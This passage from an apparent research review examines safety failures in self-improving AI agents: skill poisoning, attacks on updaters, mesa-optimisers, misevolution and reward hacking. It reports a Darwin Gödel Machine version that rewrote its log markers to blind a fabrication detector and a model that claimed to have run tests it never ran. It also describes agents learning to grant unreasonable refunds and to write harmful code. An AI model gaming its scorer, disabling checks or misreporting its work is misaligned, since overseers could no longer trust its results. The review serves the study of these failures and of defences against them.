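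On Anything2Skill, attacks succeeded 85% of the time with the original list of 16 patterns. Expanding the list to 54 patterns cut the success rate to 20%, and adding the review cut it to 5%. The researchers wrote the extra patterns after seeing which attacks had got through, so a new attack might succeed more often.

### Undoing a bad lesson

Rollback is easy if the harm stays in one file and someone has kept an earlier version. It becomes harder once other skills or memories are based on that file. Restoring the whole agent to an earlier date would remove all the affected files, but also everything useful the agent had learned since.

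MemTX handles this more selectively. When someone withdraws a record, it follows the stored links, revokes the conclusions based on that record and sets aside any summaries for rebuilding. In the refund scenarios, it withdrew everything it should have on four models and 96% of it on the fifth. It cannot repair a dependency that nobody recorded or reverse a refund already issued.

Many systems do not reliably enforce even simple withdrawals. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) cites a test of five memory systems in which none enforced every withdrawal. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) mentions PSN, a system that locates faults in a network of skills and rolls them back, which is closer to what recovering from poisoned skills would require.

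The agent may also relearn the bad lesson. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents using a poisoned skill will produce new records that repeat its instruction, and a later evolver could mistake those records for independent support. They ran only one round of learning, so this is still a conjecture. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing derived content or on whether agents stay safe once they start learning again.

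### Attacks on the updater itself

All the attacks described here changed what an updater read, such as queries, scores, tasks or records, and the harm ended up in a stored prompt or skill. The updater's own instructions, code and weights stayed the same. Gong and colleagues describe an agent that weakens its own admission checks, but the example is hypothetical, and nobody appears to have published an attack that deliberately corrupts an editable updater.

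Few systems have had a learned improvement procedure for attackers to target. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that even agents that rewrite their own code may still use a fixed procedure to generate and evaluate the changes. This is beginning to change with *Skill∞* (2026), which stores its procedure for improving skills as a skill, refines it on several practice tasks, and then uses it to improve many other skills. The procedure is the counterpart of θ in a learned optimiser. An attacker who poisoned the practice tasks might affect every skill the procedure later improved.

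*AReaL-RSI* (2026) shows that checks on such changes can be limited. A lead agent reviews completed research runs and proposes revisions to the reusable instructions and tools that guide later ones. The system checks that each revision cites evidence, has the right structure and includes the necessary resources, but it does not require anyone to run the new scripts or show that the revision improves future work.

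Corrupting an updater might be harder than corrupting a skill. The bad lesson would have to survive being turned into general advice about writing skills and still cause the intended harm in a particular job. But a successful attack would be much harder to undo, because the corrupted updater could already have approved many other changes, and someone would have to re-examine them all. Gong and colleagues therefore want an authority to approve any change to an updater or evaluator, and the change must not be able to alter or replace that authority.

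## Can the improvement process go wrong with no outside attacker?

An improvement process can keep harmful changes even when no attacker has corrupted the score, because the outer loop selects whatever raises the score. A change can raise it by doing the job better, by interfering with the measurement, or by altering the conditions so that the job becomes easier.

These failures are a security problem partly because, like an attack, they can leave behind a stored rule, skill or set of weights that scores well and does harm. An attacker who learns of such a weakness can also exploit it.

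### Making the data easier to predict

Suppose a news site scores its recommender on how accurately it predicts which articles people will click. The recommender could raise its score by learning to predict better, or by driving away the readers whose tastes are hardest to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any case where an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. Such a shift isn't always bad. For example, a collision alarm changes its own data when it prevents crashes.

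In their terms, an incentive is present if acting on it would improve performance. It is revealed if a learner with unlimited capacity and training would learn to act on it, and hidden if the learner would not. A recommender that learns only from whether each prediction was right gets no signal linking today's articles to next month's readers, so the incentive to change its audience stays hidden. An outer loop that compares recommenders over longer periods can reveal that incentive, even if it still scores them on accuracy.

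Krueger and colleagues built two small tests of this. In the forecasting test, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. However, guessing more than 0.5 for the second number makes the first number exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always guessing zero gives an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. Always guessing just over 0.5 for the second number gives about 0 + 1.25 = 1.25. The worse guess adds about 0.25 to the average error now and removes 1 at the next step. Gradient descent on the current error responds only to the increase, so it pulls the guess back to zero.

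In the other test, a learner plays a game against its own previous choice. Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step, but cooperating adds 1 to the reward at the next step. The researchers set the learner to count only the current reward, so it should defect. Cooperating counts as a failure because it stands for manipulating future conditions.

The outer loop used population-based training, which trains many learners at once. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, then randomly changes settings such as the step size. Because it copies learners' parameters as well as their settings, it can spread a behaviour directly.

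Ordinary gradient learners with no outer loop almost always passed both tests. With population-based training, the same learners often failed, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that happens to manipulate its future and score well, which the outer loop then copies.

Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's reward, can reveal the incentive without an outer loop. In three of five runs in the same study, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, even though it was set to count only the current reward. If both previous choices were equally common, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −0.5. But a learner that usually repeats its last choice mostly experiences defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, so it overestimates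 cooperation relative to defection.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner improves future conditions in one copy, the next learner there gets the benefit, so the outer loop is less likely to select the learner that made the improvement. In the two tests, context swapping cut the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although small populations with replacement at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

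Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where showing readers a topic increases their interest in it and readers visit less if they dislike what they see. Population-based training raised accuracy faster but also changed the readers and their interests faster. Swapping may have worked poorly because every recommender changes its audience somewhat, so each one receives readers whom the others have already made easier to predict. This drift is built into the simulation, so the result shows that an outer loop can speed it up, but not that one has done so on a real news site.

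### Could a learned algorithm pursue a different objective?

In Krueger and colleagues' tests, the learner optimises the intended score by unintended means. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argues that training could also produce a model with a different objective.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent trained to reach the door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so "reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same score. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might navigate competently to a red object instead of the door. More training in the original mazes would not help, because it would reward both objectives equally.

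Hubinger and colleagues' argument concerns mesa-optimisers, their term for trained models that search internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that do well by some objective represented inside the model. People often confuse these with learned optimisers such as VeLO, which was deliberately built to optimise and changes another model's parameters. A mesa-optimiser could be a network that steers a robot by comparing possible routes while its own parameters stay fixed, and its developers may never have intended it to search. Hubinger and colleagues explicitly set aside systems whose task is to optimise.

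The small transformers that learn regression from a prompt are a borderline case. The simplest one makes the same prediction as a step of gradient descent, but it uses a fixed formula and does not compare alternatives.

A serious objection is that the argument supports few predictions without evidence about particular systems. Hubinger and colleagues concede much of this. They call the conditions that produce mesa-optimisers "very poorly understood", offer theory instead of examples, and say that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous ones. In their maze example, the agent might go to the blue door, go to a red object or get lost, and the argument does not establish how likely each outcome is. Even an agent that went to the red object might only have a habit of steering towards red. Someone would have to examine its internal workings to establish that it was searching for a way to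 reach an objective.

The argument does establish the narrower claim that a training score cannot distinguish between objectives that agree on every training task. That is a good reason to test a model on unfamiliar tasks, whether or not it searches internally.

### Agents that learn the wrong lesson

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from particular self-evolving agents, which retrain their own model, store memories, make tools or revise their workflow. The paper uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that drifts into harmful behaviour nobody intended.

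One simulated customer-service agent stored its past conversations along with the customers' ratings. Its behaviour stayed stable for dozens of rounds, then became much less safe at round 60. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then learned to associate refunds with high ratings. The researchers tested it on only ten queries every ten rounds, so the size and timing of the change are approximate.

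They also wrote histories in which a shortcut had earned good ratings, and gave them to leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models took the shortcut against the interests of the user or the company in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the histories. Because the histories were invented, the experiment doesn't measure how often a model would come to have such a history, only how readily it would follow one.

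The table gives results for two coding agents on requests for harmful code. The memory agent had summarised its experience of ordinary software repairs, and the workflow agent had searched for a better way to organise its steps.

| Agent and measure | Before self-improvement | After | After with a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
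| Workflow: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: produced harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The improved workflow, which looked innocent, generated three answers and combined them. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which could also be the most harmful. Safety instructions told the memory agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules and told the workflow's combining step to consider safety, but neither instruction restored the original behaviour.

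Models that retrained themselves gradually became less safe, even when the data they generated contained nothing openly harmful. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes a similar decline in agents that repeatedly earned high rewards for breaking their constraints, and reports that the behaviour could spread from one agent to others.

### Unsafe skills that worked

A user might ask a coding agent to set up a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and to save this as the standard set-up. The task succeeds, so the agent stores the procedure as a skill. Weeks later, someone asks for the standard set-up on a new project, and the agent sends that project's settings to the same address. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens.

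The benchmark has 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence alternates between harmful and related harmless tasks, then ends with three harmless tasks in a new session that keeps only the skill library. All 21 combinations of agent and skill-learning method wrote unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session.

This is partly an attack, because nine tasks in each sequence come from a malicious user. But that user cannot edit the skills or see the later tasks, and the system itself saves what worked. When the researchers replaced the harmful tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. But in a closer study of two combinations, average harm was already 16.0% before any harmful task, and it rose to 35.3% after three. How much harm arises without a malicious user therefore seems to depend heavily on the system.

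They also tested a defence called SafeEvolve. When the agent writes a skill, a critic marks the unsafe passages, and a second component may delete or narrow them but never add text. SafeEvolve favours useful, low-risk skills when the agent later looks for one, and retires skills that keep leading to harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, also checks that a repaired skill still works on harmless tasks.

The results below are for one agent, OpenClaw, averaged over two skill-learning methods. SecureClaw and ClawKeeper are existing security tools for that agent.

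| Defence | Harm in the new session | Harmless tasks completed in the new session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve's controls, using only usefulness signals | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SecureClaw | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve had the lowest rate of harm, but each row covers only 150 tasks, so its lead over SecureClaw is only one task. SecureClaw also let the agent complete many more harmless tasks. Discarding skills that weren't useful removed more than half the harm, which suggests that many unsafe skills were also poor.

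### Programs that exploit their scorer

In evolutionary program search, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the highest-scoring programs become starting points for the next round. A program that exploits a flaw in the evaluator can therefore become the basis for many later programs. Exploiting the flaw is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended job.

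Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, encountered reward hacking while developing classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system, both to design the classifiers and to improve the prompts that tested them. During the search for test prompts, some prompts grew so long that they crashed the servers, and the evaluator counted each missing response as a successful attack. The researchers fixed this by counting a missing response as a failed attack.

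In the search for classifier designs, some candidates scored well partly because of a lucky random start, and the search then built on them. The final design was still better than the original, but by less than its optimised score suggested. Testing each candidate with several random starts reduced the problem.

Other evaluators had similarly simple gaps. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), programs had to choose which items to keep in a limited memory. One program kept everything because the evaluator never checked the limit. An AlphaEvolve user quoted in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) described a program that redefined what the length of a list meant. A language model that reviewed experiments before they ran caught many common loopholes, but new ones still appeared during the search.

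Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, instead had a second model review each program's code during the search. The task was to fit 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible, and the best known total is about 2.636. Without the reviewer, some programs written by GPT-5.2-Codex scored over ten billion. The reviewer rejected between 8% and 17% of GPT-5.2-Codex's programs and none by the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. This might mean that stronger models exploit evaluators more, but each set-up ran only twice. The reviewer also did not improve the best genuine result, perhaps because discarding any total above 3 was enough to identify that result afterwards.

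### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The system keeps an archive of versions, tests each new one on programming tasks, and picks promising versions to modify further. In the main experiment, the process raised the share of solved tasks on one benchmark from 20% to 50%.

In a separate experiment, the researchers wanted the agent to stop inventing tool use. The underlying language model sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that they had passed, when it had run none. To detect this, the agent's code added markers to the log whenever the agent used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call. Scores ranged from 0 to 2, with higher scores for less invention.

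One version scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, without solving the problem. Despite an instruction not to change the markers in its code, it had replaced them with a tidier log format, so the detector could no longer find them. A hurried reviewer might have mistaken the edit for routine cleanup. The edit does not show whether the model meant to cheat. Another version did reduce the fabrication but scored 1.67, so selecting by score alone would have chosen the version that had disabled the detector.

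The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agent, and they report that such cheating was more frequent when the functions were visible. Hiding them was not enough because the checks relied on markers in code that the agent could edit. The researchers could still trace what had happened using the archive of changes.

### Telling an accident from an attack

An attacker chooses the harm and usually tries to hide it, for example behind a trigger. An accidental exploit is often easier to find because it tends to appear wherever the system earns its score. A total of ten billion for 26 circles is obviously wrong, but excellent ratings for a customer-service agent don't look like an error, and a company might notice the cost of the refunds long before it worked out why the agent was giving them.

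The records may not show whether someone caused the drift on purpose. A customer who knows that the agent learns from ratings could demand an unreasonable refund and then give a high rating to manipulate the agent, and the log would look the same as after an honest exchange. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a deliberate version of this drift, in which an attacker biases the standards an agent uses to judge itself. The agent then rewards the outputs the attacker wants and learns from them, which biases its standards further.

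Defences that check who supplied something do little against accidents. A signature or provenance record would show that the refund lesson came from a real customer and the company's own software. Requiring support from several users might delay the lesson, but the system could still learn it because many honest customers like refunds.

Separating the scorer from whatever it scores helps in both cases. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), an agent that improves another agent's surrounding code can read test results and even expected answers, but it can write only to that code and its own workspace, and the scoring programs run elsewhere. This separation would also stop an attacker who had taken over the agent from editing the scorer, but it would not fix a flaw in the scoring rule. It would have protected the Darwin Gödel Machine's detector only if the markers had also come from outside the agent's code.

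Kramár and colleagues recommend tracking measures that the search does not optimise, and starting with small runs to find loopholes. For the refund agent, such a measure could be the cost of refunds. Tracking it would also expose a clumsy attack, but a backdoor could leave every measure unchanged until its trigger appeared. Checking skills when an agent writes them and again when it uses them also works against both accidental failures and attacks, because it examines what a skill does, whoever is responsible for it.

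Restoring an earlier version can remove a bad change whatever its cause, but if there was an attack, the defender must also shut out the attacker. If the change was an accident, the improvement process may well find the same loophole again unless someone corrects the way it scores changes.
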